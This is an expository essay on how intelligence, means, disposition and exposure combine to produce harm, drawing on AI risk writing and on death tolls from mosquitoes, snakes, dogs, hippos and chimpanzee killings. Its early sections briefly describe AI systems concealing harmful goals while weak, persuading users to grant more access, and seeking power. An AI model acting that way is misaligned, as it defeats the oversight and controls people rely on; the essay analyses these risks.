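# How intelligence relates to the capacity to cause harm in animals, humans and machines

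## Intelligence, means, disposition and exposure

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve new problems. Either intelligence or the capacity to cause harm can exist without the other. A stroke in the brainstem can leave a person with locked-in syndrome, awake and thinking clearly but unable to speak or move. However intelligent the patient is, they can change almost nothing in the outside world. An asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs has no mind, but it could wreck human civilisation.

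Animals, armed individuals, governments and, lately, computer programs that act on their own can all harm people. The link between intelligence and harm has drawn attention mainly because of the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) much cleverer than humans would also be much more dangerous. Whether this is true depends first on how much the word "intelligence" covers, and then on what else an agent needs in order to do harm.

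### Two definitions of intelligence

Psychologists have mostly defined intelligence by listing mental abilities. Fifty-two experts in the field signed a statement describing it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would also fit a dog, a robot or a chatbot, so *Universal Intelligence* defines intelligence by results, as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat abilities such as reasoning and planning as causes of those results, and leave open that another kind of mind might get the same results from abilities humans lack.

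They also turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent, π, receives observations and rewards from an environment, μ, and answers with an action from a fixed menu. The total reward it can expect in that environment is V, which they cap at 1. The agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes environment μ, so simple environments count more than complicated ones. Nobody can compute this sum for a real agent. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real-world agents directly.

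Read literally, however, the informal sentence makes "more intelligent agents are more powerful" nearly true by definition, because power is roughly the ability to get what one wants in many circumstances, and that is how the sentence defines intelligence. It would also imply that the locked-in patient's stroke took away most of the patient's intelligence, since it took away most of the patient's ability to achieve goals. Neurologists would reject that conclusion.

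The online essay *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* similarly objects that a gift of a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals almost anywhere, yet nobody would say it had made the person more intelligent. A commenter replied that the money belongs to the environment and that the agent brings only its reasoning. The author answered that physical strength and charisma seem to be properties of the person just as much as reasoning does.

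The commenter is right about the formula. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent only chooses an action, and the environment determines what the action does. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The player contributes only the guess, while the coins and the payout belong to the environment, as muscles or weapons would. A high score therefore doesn't imply power in any particular environment. It is an average over all the environments in the sum, and the agent may be in one where nothing it does has any effect, or where the sensible choice is fatal. Legg and Hutter describe a fatal case in which a questioner gives the player $10 for each "yes" but, unknown to the player, will shoot if the answer is "yes" in the 13th round. An intelligent player learns the pattern and is shot, while a very dim one might miss it, say "no" in that round and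 survive.

So the formal definition does not imply that intelligence brings power, and the informal one implies it only by assuming it. From here on, "intelligence" has the narrower sense of problem-solving ability, which excludes strength, tools, money, authority and past success. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the same choice in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which argues that advanced AI could be catastrophic. By "more intelligent than humans" he means better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he expressly sets aside broader notions such as "achieving objectives". He therefore has to show separately that better thinking would bring power.

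The line between intelligence and means is not always clear. Charisma is partly skill in reasoning about other people, and only some definitions of intelligence include factual knowledge. This ambiguity does not affect cases where thinking of an action is very different from being able to carry it out.

### Deciding and acting

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), the physician John Sotos bases an argument about AI on the locked-in patient. He divides anything dangerous into a central system, which has some degree of intelligence and makes the decisions, and peripheral systems, through which it alters the world. Nuclear weapons, biotechnology and words are all peripheral systems. Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, for example, helped to bring on the American Revolution. The loss of speech is part of what locks the patient in, although many such patients can still move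 their eyes and some spell out messages by blinking. At the other extreme, Sotos describes an asteroid as a peripheral system with a central system of zero intelligence, and he treats the smallpox virus the same way.

On this view, one cannot tell what harm a mind could do without knowing what it is connected to. Sotos therefore recommends assuming the worst about the central system and limiting what the peripheral systems can do. The United States has worked for decades on controls that stop an unauthorised person from launching its nuclear weapons. But networks that supply food, water and energy are connected to the internet without comparable protection, and a criminal of ordinary intelligence can reach them. Sotos also calculates that a superintelligence (a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds humans in almost every cognitive field) would add little risk, though this calculation depends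 on further assumptions.

Counting words as a peripheral system is correct, but it makes the division less clear than Sotos suggests. A rifle can only fire, whereas speech can persuade someone to fire a rifle, open a door or hand over a password. So an agent that can only talk may gain the use of any other peripheral system whose owner it can persuade. Sotos accepts that a superintelligence tricking human accomplices into making a plague is an internally consistent scenario, but replies that malicious humans with specialised software could do the same thing sooner.

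AI researchers use the term "affordances", borrowed from psychology, for what Sotos calls peripheral systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use it for the extent of an AI system's possible actions, and hence its capacity to bring about the outcomes it aims at. They write that a person with locked-in syndrome has zero affordances. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system in its surroundings. An AI model may be able to write a persuasive email, but it cannot send one without access to a mail server. Stix and colleagues distinguish affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use them. For example, a system might have access to a social media site to read posts but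 lack permission to publish any.

Affordances are easy to underestimate. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI confined to an isolated computer has some affordances, because its operators read what it writes. They also argue that an AI limited to the internet would not be severely restricted, since human hackers do a great deal of damage online and the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

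### The four factors

How much harm an agent causes depends on its intelligence, its means, its disposition (what it is inclined to do) and its exposure (how often it is in a position to do it to anyone). Stix and colleagues use a similar set of terms for AI systems. The last column of the table applies each factor to an invented case, a technician at a city waterworks.

| Factor | What it covers | Nearest term in Stix and colleagues | The technician |
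|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The ability to learn, reason, plan and solve new problems | Capabilities | How well the technician can work out how the plant behaves |
| Means | Whatever turns a decision into an effect on the world | Affordances and permissions | Keys, passwords, access to the controls |
| Disposition | What the agent tends to do with its abilities, including whether and whom it attacks | Propensities | Whether the technician would ever want to hurt the customers |
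| Exposure | How often the agent comes into contact with those it could harm | Deployment context | How many people drink the water, and how often the technician is on shift |

The match with the AI terms is loose, especially in the bottom row. Stix and colleagues use "deployment context" to mean an AI system's task and the setting in which it performs it. A military AI that only transcribes archive documents presents a different risk from one in an active targeting system. Deployment context therefore covers how bad a failure would be as well as how many people the system comes near. They advise governments to focus on context, affordances and permissions, because researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities and propensities would let an AI escape human control, or at what level.

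Giving an agent a score for each factor and adding up the scores would be a mistake. The locked-in patient would come out with a respectable total thanks to high marks for intelligence, when the right answer is close to zero. A product comes nearer:

$$\text{expected harm} = E \times d \times s(I, M)$$

Here E is the number of encounters in a year, d is the share of encounters in which the agent does something harmful, and s is the average damage each time, which depends on intelligence, I, and means, M. Suppose an animal meets 1,000 people a year, attacks one in a hundred of them, and kills half of those it attacks, so it kills five people a year. The number of deaths is proportional to both the number of encounters and the share that end in an attack. The effect of greater intelligence is harder to predict, because intelligence acts through s, and its effect on s depends on the means. Without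 means, s is zero at any level of intelligence, but with enough means it can be enormous even when intelligence is zero, as with the asteroid.

The formula only lists the factors and doesn't show how they change one another. Intelligence can increase means. Clever people often earn money and make useful friends, and Stix and colleagues warn that a future AI might persuade its users to give it more affordances and permissions. Carlsmith argues that a capable agent that makes plans has a reason to gain power whatever its final aim, since power helps with nearly every aim. Means also affect intelligence. Money buys education and time to think, and on a larger scale, Magnus Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, describes progress as a cycle in which better materials make it possible to harvest more energy, which leads to better knowledge and better materials again.

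Disposition can also change with intelligence. A more intelligent agent may see that it would lose more than it gained by attacking, or that a well-meant plan is doing damage. The essay on intelligence and other resources distinguishes the two mainly because more intelligence can help a well-intentioned agent correct its course, while more money or strength may only speed it along a harmful one. If the agent has bad intentions, more intelligence makes matters worse. Behaviour can also mislead because it depends on means. Bengio and colleagues reason that an AI with harmful goals would do best to hide them while it was weaker than the humans around it, so good conduct under tight restrictions would be poor evidence of good conduct without them.

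Much of the disagreement between Sotos and writers who fear superintelligence more than he does is about how quickly intelligence can be turned into means. The conversion cannot start without at least one channel to the outside, and it takes time. Sotos observes that if a machine's plan called for seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, even a brilliant planner could not produce them at once, and humans could interfere in the meantime. His argument is reasonable for physical goods but weaker for means that already exist and that somebody could be persuaded to share.

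### Harm done, capacity for harm, and who has it

An agent's capacity for harm is different from its record of harm. Capacity is the damage the agent could do with its present intelligence and means if it set out to and people were within reach. The record is the harm it has already done, which reflects all four factors. Nuclear arsenals have killed nobody in war since 1945, but they could do more damage than any other weapon. Stix and colleagues make a related distinction for AI between capability, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, and propensity, which is what it tends to do in actual use.

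A long record of harm therefore shows some capacity to cause it, but the absence of harm proves very little about capacity, since it may reflect a mild disposition, a lack of contact, or good safeguards. The animals that kill the most people each year need not be the ones with the greatest capacity to kill. Bengio and colleagues make the related point that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if its consequences are severe enough.

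Comparisons also go wrong when they set an individual against a group. Humans can build a hydrogen bomb, but no human could do it alone. Carlsmith remarks that one person without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and that the powerful human actors are and have been groups with technology. A swarm of insects does roughly what its members would do separately, multiplied by their number, whereas an army or a company can do things that none of its members could do at all. Whoever directs such an organisation can use that capacity, as Stalin did with the Soviet security apparatus. Part of what people credit to human intelligence comes from such organisations and from the knowledge that earlier generations left them.

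### Why species are hard to rank

Testing whether more intelligent species are more dangerous requires a way to compare intelligence across species, and the usual measures disagree. Sperm whales and elephants have much heavier brains than humans. Relative to body weight, human brains are heavier than theirs, but those of some shrews and small birds are heavier still. Neuron counts give different rankings depending on which part of the brain is counted. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but most of them are in the cerebellum, which deals largely with movement. The cerebral cortex, which does more of the reasoning, has about three times as many neurons in a human as in an elephant.

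Testing behaviour directly seems more promising, and researchers do give the same battery of tasks to several species, but the ranking depends on the tasks. Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a test that relies on vision will underestimate them. Experimenters also cannot explain the goal of a test to an animal. They have to reward it with food until it learns what to do, and a low score may mean that it never understood the task. There is also no obvious way to check the results. IQ scores in children predict school performance, but animals have no equivalent of school. Legg and Hutter point out that if the standard were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

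Rough comparisons of intelligence are still possible. Carlsmith accepts that intelligence has many dimensions, and compares it to the quality of a house, which depends on many things, though a mansion can still be better than a shack. Humans are more intelligent than mosquitoes on any measure of learning and planning. There may be no useful answer to whether a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a killer whale, but we can explain why each attacks the victims it does without ranking them.

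## Mosquitoes, snakes and dogs: the animals that kill the most people

Mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal, humans included. Hannah Ritchie and Fiona Spooner of the statistics website Our World in Data estimate in *What are the world's deadliest animals* (2026) that mosquitoes killed about 760,000 people in 2023. Humans came second, killing about 600,000 people in homicides and wars. The large predators people tend to fear killed very few. The table gives ten of the 21 entries in their chart. The chart's smaller figures also appear in Superfactful's *Mosquitos and Snakes Kill Hundreds of Thousands of People Annually*.

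| Animal | People killed in 2023 | Main way it kills |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes | 760,000 | Carrying malaria and other diseases |
| Humans | 600,000 | Homicide and war |
| Snakes | 100,000 | Venom |
| Dogs | 40,000 | Mostly rabies |
| Freshwater snails | 14,000 | Carrying parasitic worms |
| Elephants | 1,000 | Trampling and goring |
| Big cats | 300 | Bites |
| Hippos | More than 50 | Bites and trampling |
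| Sharks | 6 | Bites |
| Wolves | 5 | Bites |

Sharks kill so few people that researchers can log each case. They use statistical models to estimate deaths from malaria and snakebite, because many victims die in villages far from a hospital and not every death is logged. Ritchie and Spooner rounded their figures and claim confidence only in the relative orders of magnitude.

The snake figure is especially uncertain. *Global mortality of snakebite envenoming between 1990 and 2019*, by researchers on the Global Burden of Disease project, gives 63,400 deaths for 2019, with a plausible range from 38,900 to 78,600. The researchers relied partly on verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives how a person died. Official records can be far too low. According to Vox's *This animal kills 100,000 people a year. Why can’t we stop it?*, India has roughly half of the world's snakebite deaths,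 yet its official reports long showed only about 1,000 a year. If 63,400 is right, snakes still kill more people than dogs do, but Ritchie and Spooner's claim that snakes kill more people than all the animals below them combined would be false, since those animals kill about 81,000.

The mosquito figure fits better with other estimates. Malaria accounts for over 80% of it, and other diseases such as dengue and yellow fever account for about 100,000 deaths. In *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024. Adding 100,000 for the other diseases gives 710,000, which is still more than humans kill by violence, but not by much. About 95% of the malaria deaths were in WHO's African Region, and most of the dead were children under five.

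### How a mosquito kills

A mosquito bite does little harm by itself. Malaria comes from *Plasmodium*, a single-celled parasite that needs both mosquitoes and a host such as a human to complete its life cycle. Female *Anopheles* mosquitoes bite people because they need the protein in blood to make eggs. When one bites someone who has malaria, she swallows parasites with the blood. The parasites breed in her gut, and about ten days later their offspring reach her salivary glands. When she bites someone after that, she injects saliva to keep the blood flowing, and the parasites go in with it.

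The parasites travel to the liver and multiply there, usually for a week or two, without causing symptoms. Then they enter the bloodstream, invade red blood cells, multiply inside them and burst them. This cycle repeats every two or three days and causes bouts of fever. Most patients recover. In severe cases, the patient loses so many red blood cells that the blood cannot carry enough oxygen, or infected cells stick to the walls of small blood vessels and block blood flow to the brain. Meanwhile, another mosquito may bite the patient and pick up the parasites.

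The mosquito carries the parasite that does the damage, and neither is trying to kill anyone. The female mosquito finds people by their breath, warmth and smell, and bites them to feed. The parasite has no nervous system. Natural selection favored parasites that multiplied well in blood, and the illness is a by-product. The patient's death does not help the parasite, since mosquitoes do not feed on corpses and so cannot carry it to anyone else.

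### Is the mosquito the killer?

A mosquito can give people malaria only if it carries the parasite. *Anopheles* mosquitoes still live in many of the 47 countries that WHO has certified as malaria-free. In the terms of the previous section, the parasite is most of the mosquito's means of causing harm, and the mosquito does not know that it is infected. There is still a practical reason to blame the mosquito, because nets and insecticides work by stopping mosquitoes.

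The chart also applies a different standard to humans than to other animals. It attributes 14,000 deaths to freshwater snails because they carry parasitic worms, which leave the snail, swim through the water and burrow into a person's skin. By that standard, it should also attribute deaths to humans when they pass diseases to one another. Tuberculosis, which spreads through coughing, kills more than a million people a year, and adding it would move humans to the top. If the chart left out all disease and counted only direct attacks, mosquitoes would fall to zero and humans would again come first. TIME's *What's the World's Deadliest Creature* uses an even broader definition of a deadly animal and includes deer, because they run in front of cars.

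The mosquito therefore comes first only if one counts disease for other animals but only violence for humans. This is reasonable for a list of the animals people most need protection from, but less useful for comparing what different agents do, because it counts an insect carrying an infection the same way as a soldier firing a gun.

### Snakes and dogs

Venomous snakes produce their own weapon, which evolved mainly to subdue prey such as rodents and frogs. They mostly bite people in defence, for example when a farmer steps on one. Depending on the species, the venom can stop blood from clotting, destroy tissue or paralyse the breathing muscles. Occupational Health & Safety's *WHO Tries to Quantify Annual Toll of Animal Bites* (2013) reports WHO estimates of up to 5 million snakebites and 400,000 amputations a year.

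Dogs also carry disease, and most of the people they kill die of rabies rather than from the bite itself. Rabies is caused by a virus that spreads in saliva. The virus infects the dog's brain and often makes the dog aggressive, so it affects the dog's disposition to attack as well as its means of killing. Prompt vaccination can stop the virus before it travels along the victim's nerves to the brain, but almost everyone who develops symptoms dies. The 2013 estimate was 55,000 rabies deaths a year, most of them from dogs. Official counts depend on what each country reports, and Our World in Data's *Reported deaths from rabies* (2026) explains that some countries include only laboratory-confirmed cases.

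Dogs descend from wolves and are generally tamer, yet on these figures they kill about 8,000 times as many people. Much of the difference is due to exposure, since hundreds of millions of dogs live in streets and homes, while few people ever meet a wolf. *Animal-related injuries in a resource-limited setting* (Gilyoma, Mabula and Chalya, 2013) studied 452 patients with animal injuries at a hospital in north-western Tanzania. Although the country has lions and hippos, 61% of the patients had dog bites.

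### Danger per encounter

Ritchie and Spooner remark that they would rather be locked in a room with a mosquito than with a lion. They attribute the low death tolls of large predators to exposure, because people can avoid a lion more easily than an insect. Rough death rates per incident support them. WHO's figures of 610,000 malaria deaths and 282 million cases give about one death per 460 cases. For snakes, 100,000 deaths from 5 million bites is one in 50. Hippos killed more than half of the people in officially recorded attacks. Of these three animals, mosquitoes therefore kill the most people in total but are the least deadly per incident. Infections, bites and hippo attacks are different kinds of event, but the mosquito's rate would be even lower if it were calculated per bite, because most mosquito bites do not transmit malaria.

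The hippo figures come from *A synthesis of human conflict with an African megaherbivore; the common hippopotamus* (2022), a review that found very little data behind the popular claim that hippos kill more people than any other African animal. In the records of Uganda's game department from 1923 to 1994, 87% of hippo attacks were fatal, compared with 75% for lions and 67% for elephants. But records from Mozambique put elephants highest at 84%, followed by crocodiles at 79% and hippos at 55%. Such records probably miss many attacks that caused only minor injuries, which would make all these percentages too high. The total number of people killed by hippos is also uncertain, and Philip Muruthi, chief scientist of the African Wildlife Foundation, told CNN that his organisation had no credible source for it.

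Ritchie and Spooner write that, among typical safari animals, the hippo is the most likely to kill a person in a given encounter, and that it kills few people because few people meet it. Their explanation for the few deaths is plausible, since most conflict with hippos happens within a kilometre of water. The claim about encounters goes beyond these records, which show how often an attack kills but not how often an encounter leads to an attack. Nobody counts the encounters that end without one.

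The danger per encounter may also change within a species. *Human- common hippo (Hippopotamus amphibius)-conflict in the Dhidhessa Wildlife Sanctuary* reports interviews with settlers in south-western Ethiopia, 62% of whom said that people used to swim safely in the same pools as hippos. The hippos became aggressive from about 2014. Most interviewees blamed new settlements and a state farm that took the animals' land and blocked their routes. This evidence comes from people's memories, since the change was not measured.

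The risk per encounter also depends on what counts as an encounter. An estimated 600 million people visited the Australian coast in 2023 and sharks killed four of them, according to Discover Wildlife's *Mauled by a crocodile or snapped in two by a tiger*. That is one death per 150 million visitors, but hardly any visitors came near a large shark, so the risk of swimming beside one must be much higher.

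This table uses **invented numbers** for two imaginary animals to show how exposure can reverse a ranking.

| Invented figures | River animal | Biting fly |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with people per year | 2,000 | 5 billion |
| Share of encounters that cause harm | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of those harmed who die | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of death per encounter | 1 in 40 | 1 in 100,000 |
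| Deaths per year | 50 | 50,000 |

Multiplying the first three rows gives the deaths in the last. Meeting the river animal is 2,500 times as dangerous as meeting the fly, yet the fly kills 1,000 times as many people because people meet it 2.5 million times as often. If people met the river animal 2 million times a year, it would also kill 50,000 of them. They would probably fence it off or shoot it long before then, which is one reason frequent encounters with large, dangerous animals are rare.

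Real rankings vary from place to place for similar reasons. Worldwide, elephants kill more people than big cats do. But in south-eastern Tanzania, Craig Packer and Dennis Ikanda found that lions made 60% of animal attacks and hippos made 4.6%. Discover Wildlife's *What's the most dangerous animal in Africa?*, which reports their work, says the ratio would not hold elsewhere, because Tanzania has more lions than any other country.

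### What the ranking implies about intelligence

Mosquitoes and their parasites need no intelligence to kill on a large scale, but intelligence may still affect how many people an animal kills. An elephant is more intelligent than a mosquito, but it also has different weapons, lives in much smaller numbers and stays further from people, so comparing their death tolls does not isolate the effect of intelligence. That would require animals with similar means and exposure but different intelligence, and the table has no such pair. Humans are the most intelligent animals on the list and rank second, but they also live among other humans, which gives them far more opportunities to kill people than wolves have.

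Human intelligence also lowers the death tolls in the other rows. WHO estimates that malaria control helped to prevent a million deaths in 2024, so without it the toll might have been about 1.6 million instead of 610,000. In its headline, WHO credits new tools such as vaccines and better nets, but a briefing on WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) adds that rising wealth and urbanisation probably helped too. Deaths can fall quickly without any change in the mosquitoes' intelligence. Burkina Faso's reported malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026), a release from a charity that works on malaria there. Similarly, a snakebite that kills someone in a remote village might be survivable near a hospital with the right antivenom, so part of the toll from snakes depends on where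 antivenom is available.

Mosquitoes and malaria parasites have also evolved ways around some of these defences without any intelligence. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) lists confirmed mosquito resistance to pyrethroids, the main insecticides on bed nets, in 48 of the 53 countries that reported. In 46 countries, some malaria parasites have lost a gene for a protein that rapid tests detect, so the tests can miss them. The insecticides killed susceptible mosquitoes, while the few with protective mutations survived and bred. Natural selection can produce what looks like a clever response, but it depends on useful mutations and cannot prepare mosquitoes for a chemical they have never met. People can look ahead, and manufacturers now add a second ingredient to nets to deal with resistant mosquitoes. These nets rose from 10% of nets shipped to Africa in 2019 to 84% in 2024.

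## Chimpanzees and killer whales: intelligent, strong and different in whom they attack

Chimpanzees and killer whales are both strong enough to kill a person, and unlike mosquitoes they can plan ahead and learn from one another. Chimpanzees have killed other chimpanzees in most of the communities that scientists have followed. Killer whales kill animals as large as the blue whale, but there is no confirmed case of one killing a person in the wild. Intelligence helps explain how both species kill, but it is a poor predictor of whom they attack.

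### How chimpanzees kill

A chimpanzee community has about 20 to 200 members, who are rarely all in one place. During the day they split into parties that keep changing in size and membership. Territories overlap at the edges, so a large party sometimes meets a small one, or a single animal, from a neighbouring community. Most contacts between communities are only calls exchanged at a distance. In a few, several chimpanzees kill a stranger together, which researchers call coalitionary killing.

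Many of these attacks begin with a border patrol. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) describes how chimpanzees on patrol stay close together and travel silently towards the edge of their territory. If they find a stranger they outnumber, some may hold the victim down while others bite and hit. Both attacker and victim have only their hands and teeth to fight with, so the attacker could easily be crippled in an even fight, but outnumbering the victim removes most of that risk.

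To test whether chimpanzees judge the odds, researchers hid a loudspeaker in the forest and played the call of one strange male. Parties approached the speaker only if they included at least three adult males. In another experiment, parties with three or more males called back loudly, while smaller ones kept quiet. Lemoine and colleagues report that these experiments, combined with mathematical models, suggest that chimpanzees enter a contest when they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to 1. Chimpanzees also respond more cautiously to a complete stranger's call than to a familiar neighbour's, so they must recognise individual voices.

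Researchers have recorded no killings between chimpanzee communities at Bossou in Guinea, where human settlements surround the chimpanzees, or on the savannah at Fongoli in Senegal, where a few chimpanzees range over a huge area and may seldom meet their neighbours. But *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* describes such a killing in the dry Issa Valley of Tanzania, the first that researchers had observed in a savannah community.

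### Do humans cause the killing?

Some anthropologists have argued that people are to blame for chimpanzees killing each other, because people cut down forests, hunt, spread disease and, at some research sites, gave chimpanzees food that the animals then fought over. The main alternative is that killing evolved because it got the killers more land, food or mates. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) tested both explanations in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, using records from every major study of chimpanzees and bonobos, the two species in the genus *Pan*. They graded each killing by the strength of the evidence for it.

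| | Chimpanzees | Bonobos |
|---|---|---|
| Communities | 18 | 4 |
| Total years of observation | 426 | 92 |
| Killings observed | 58 | 0 |
| Killings inferred | 41 | 0 |
| Killings suspected | 53 | 1 |

Most of the tests used only the 99 observed and inferred killings. In 62 of them, the victim belonged to a different community from the attackers. Chimpanzees see members of their own community every day but seldom meet outsiders. At Kanyawara, a site in Uganda, they met outsiders on only 1.9% of the days researchers followed them. Each encounter was therefore far more dangerous for an outsider than for a member of the community.

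Males made up 92% of the attackers. In the 30 killings between communities where Wilson and colleagues knew how many adults and adolescents were on each side, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders eight to one. The defenders were often a mother and her infant. In some cases the attackers took the infant and let the mother go, although they seemed able to kill her too.

Wilson and colleagues then compared 16 statistical models of why some communities killed more than others. The best model used the number of adult males and population density. The data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as a model based on feeding by humans, habitat disturbance and the size of the protected area. The community that killed the most, Ngogo in Uganda's Kibale National Park, lived in fairly undisturbed forest and had never received food from researchers. Bossou, the site that people had altered the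 most, had no killings.

The case against human disturbance is stronger than the case for any particular alternative. None of the three measures of human impact had a clear effect in any version of the analysis. But when the researchers added suspected killings or the bonobo data, the effect of population density became uncertain, and only the number of males was still clearly linked to killing. The anthropologist Joan Silk doubted that the study would convince everyone and, in comments reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Monkey see, monkey kill* (2014), warned that it does not show that humans are destined for war.

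### What the killers gain

If killing evolved because it benefits the killers, communities that kill their neighbours should have more surviving young. Researchers could test this with the Ngogo chimpanzees, who killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees moved into that area and enlarged their territory by 22%.

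*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41% to 8%. The mothers had more land to feed on, and fewer hostile neighbours were left to kill their infants. Wood and colleagues checked whether the forest had become more productive and found that the share of trees bearing fruit had not increased. Their study covers only one community and one expansion, so some other change around 2009 may have contributed.

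The males who did nearly all the killing had also fathered the infants, so they shared in the benefit. If males who attacked strangers they outnumbered left more descendants, natural selection could spread the tendency to attack, much as it spread insecticide resistance among mosquitoes. The males did not need to foresee the benefit, and chimpanzees may plan a patrol without knowing how it will affect the birth rate.

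### The Ngogo split

By the 2010s Ngogo was the largest known chimpanzee community, with about 200 members. They formed two loose clusters, Western and Central, but moved between them, mated across them and shared a single territory. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 years of observations and an analysis of the animals' social networks to trace how the community split.

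Several adult males who may have held the clusters together died in 2014. The males' ranking changed the following year. On 24 June 2015, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*, the primatologist Aaron Sandel was watching a Western party approach a Central one. Normally they would have mingled, but the Western chimpanzees went quiet when they heard the others, then ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. Sandel's colleague John Mitani, who had studied the community for two decades, did not know what to make of it.

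The clusters avoided each other more and more. By 2017 they occupied separate territories and patrolled the borders, and by 2018 the split was complete, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group. Over the next seven years Western chimpanzees made 24 attacks on the Central group and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. The toll may be higher, because another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared and had shown no signs of illness. Sandel's team has recorded at least two more attacks on Central males since the period the paper covers.

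The smaller community was able to do the killing because chimpanzees travel in parties, and the total size of a community does not determine who has the advantage when two parties meet. A community of 83 can still put ten males against one.

Sandel suspects that several things strained the community's ties, including its unusual size, competition for food and mates, new alpha males, and diseases that killed adults with friends in both clusters. Researchers cannot tell from a single split which of these mattered most, and they have hardly any others to compare it with. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* cites genetic evidence that a chimpanzee community divides permanently only about once in 500 years. The one earlier report came from Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees kill former companions after a similar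 split. People had been giving the Gombe chimpanzees bananas, so sceptics could blame the feeding, an objection that does not apply to Ngogo.

News reports called the conflict a civil war. Sandel told UT Austin that he would caution against the term, although the paper's abstract compares the conflict to civil war and Scientific American quotes him using the phrase. The term is accurate in that former companions were killing one another. But people usually fight civil wars over who will govern a country, and there is no sign that the chimpanzees were fighting over anything similar.

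Chimpanzees have no religions or ethnic groups. Sandel also suggests that if broken friendships were enough to start the killing at Ngogo, religion and ethnicity may matter less in human wars than many scholars think. The Ngogo case shows that animals can divide into hostile groups without religious or ethnic differences, but not that human wars start in the same way, since a war can involve millions of people who never knew one another.

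The split helps separate intelligence from disposition because many of the same animals were present before and after it. There is no reason to think that the Western chimpanzees became more intelligent or grew better teeth between 2014 and 2018. They had already cooperated to kill outsiders, but they changed which chimpanzees they treated as outsiders.

Chimpanzees can also attack another species after years of peaceful encounters. In Loango National Park in Gabon, researchers saw nine encounters between chimpanzees and gorillas from 2014 to 2018. All were peaceful, and in two of them the animals fed in the same trees. In *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas*, Southern, Deschner and Pika (2021) report that in 2019 parties from the same chimpanzee community attacked gorillas twice and killed an infant each time. Each party had 27 chimpanzees,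 while the gorilla groups had about five and seven members. The chimpanzees ate only one of the infants, so hunger alone does not fully explain the attacks. Both attacks happened near the edge of the chimpanzees' territory, one after a patrol and the other during what looked like the start of one.

### Bonobos

Bonobos are the chimpanzees' closest living relatives. In tests of problem-solving, chimpanzees have done better with tools and bonobos with some social problems, but neither species is clearly more intelligent overall. Yet Wilson and colleagues, counting suspected cases, found one killing in 92 years of bonobo records, whereas they would have found about 33 at the chimpanzees' average rate. The difference from bonobos was statistically significant for eastern chimpanzees, such as those at Ngogo, but not for the less violent western ones.

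When neighbouring bonobo communities meet, they often stay together for hours or days, groom one another and share food. They also fight, and one fight led to a death. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting between two communities at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2024. Four females and a male from one community chased Rose, a female from the other, out of a fruiting vine and attacked her on the ground. Fifteen minutes later, a six-year-old female from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter.

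The young female carried the infant gently, but her adolescent brother dragged the infant along the ground and dropped her from about three metres. Their mother then took over and cared for the infant, moving the infant's head towards her nipples, though she may have had no milk. The infant died the next day. Gareta García and colleagues regard the death as a by-product of the fight, because nobody saw any of the attackers go for the infant and the adult who cared for her behaved as if she had adopted her. Rose was outnumbered five to one, but she escaped with wounds and was feeding again less than three hours later.

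*Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) compared aggression in nine groups of chimpanzees and 13 groups of bonobos in zoos. It found no overall difference between the species, either in all aggression or in aggression with physical contact. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than female chimpanzees, while male and female bonobos were about equally aggressive. Female bonobos attacked males more often than female chimpanzees did. Zoos make a fair comparison easier because both species get regular food and live in similar conditions. But zoo groups have no neighbours to raid, so the study cannot explain why only chimpanzees regularly kill outsiders.

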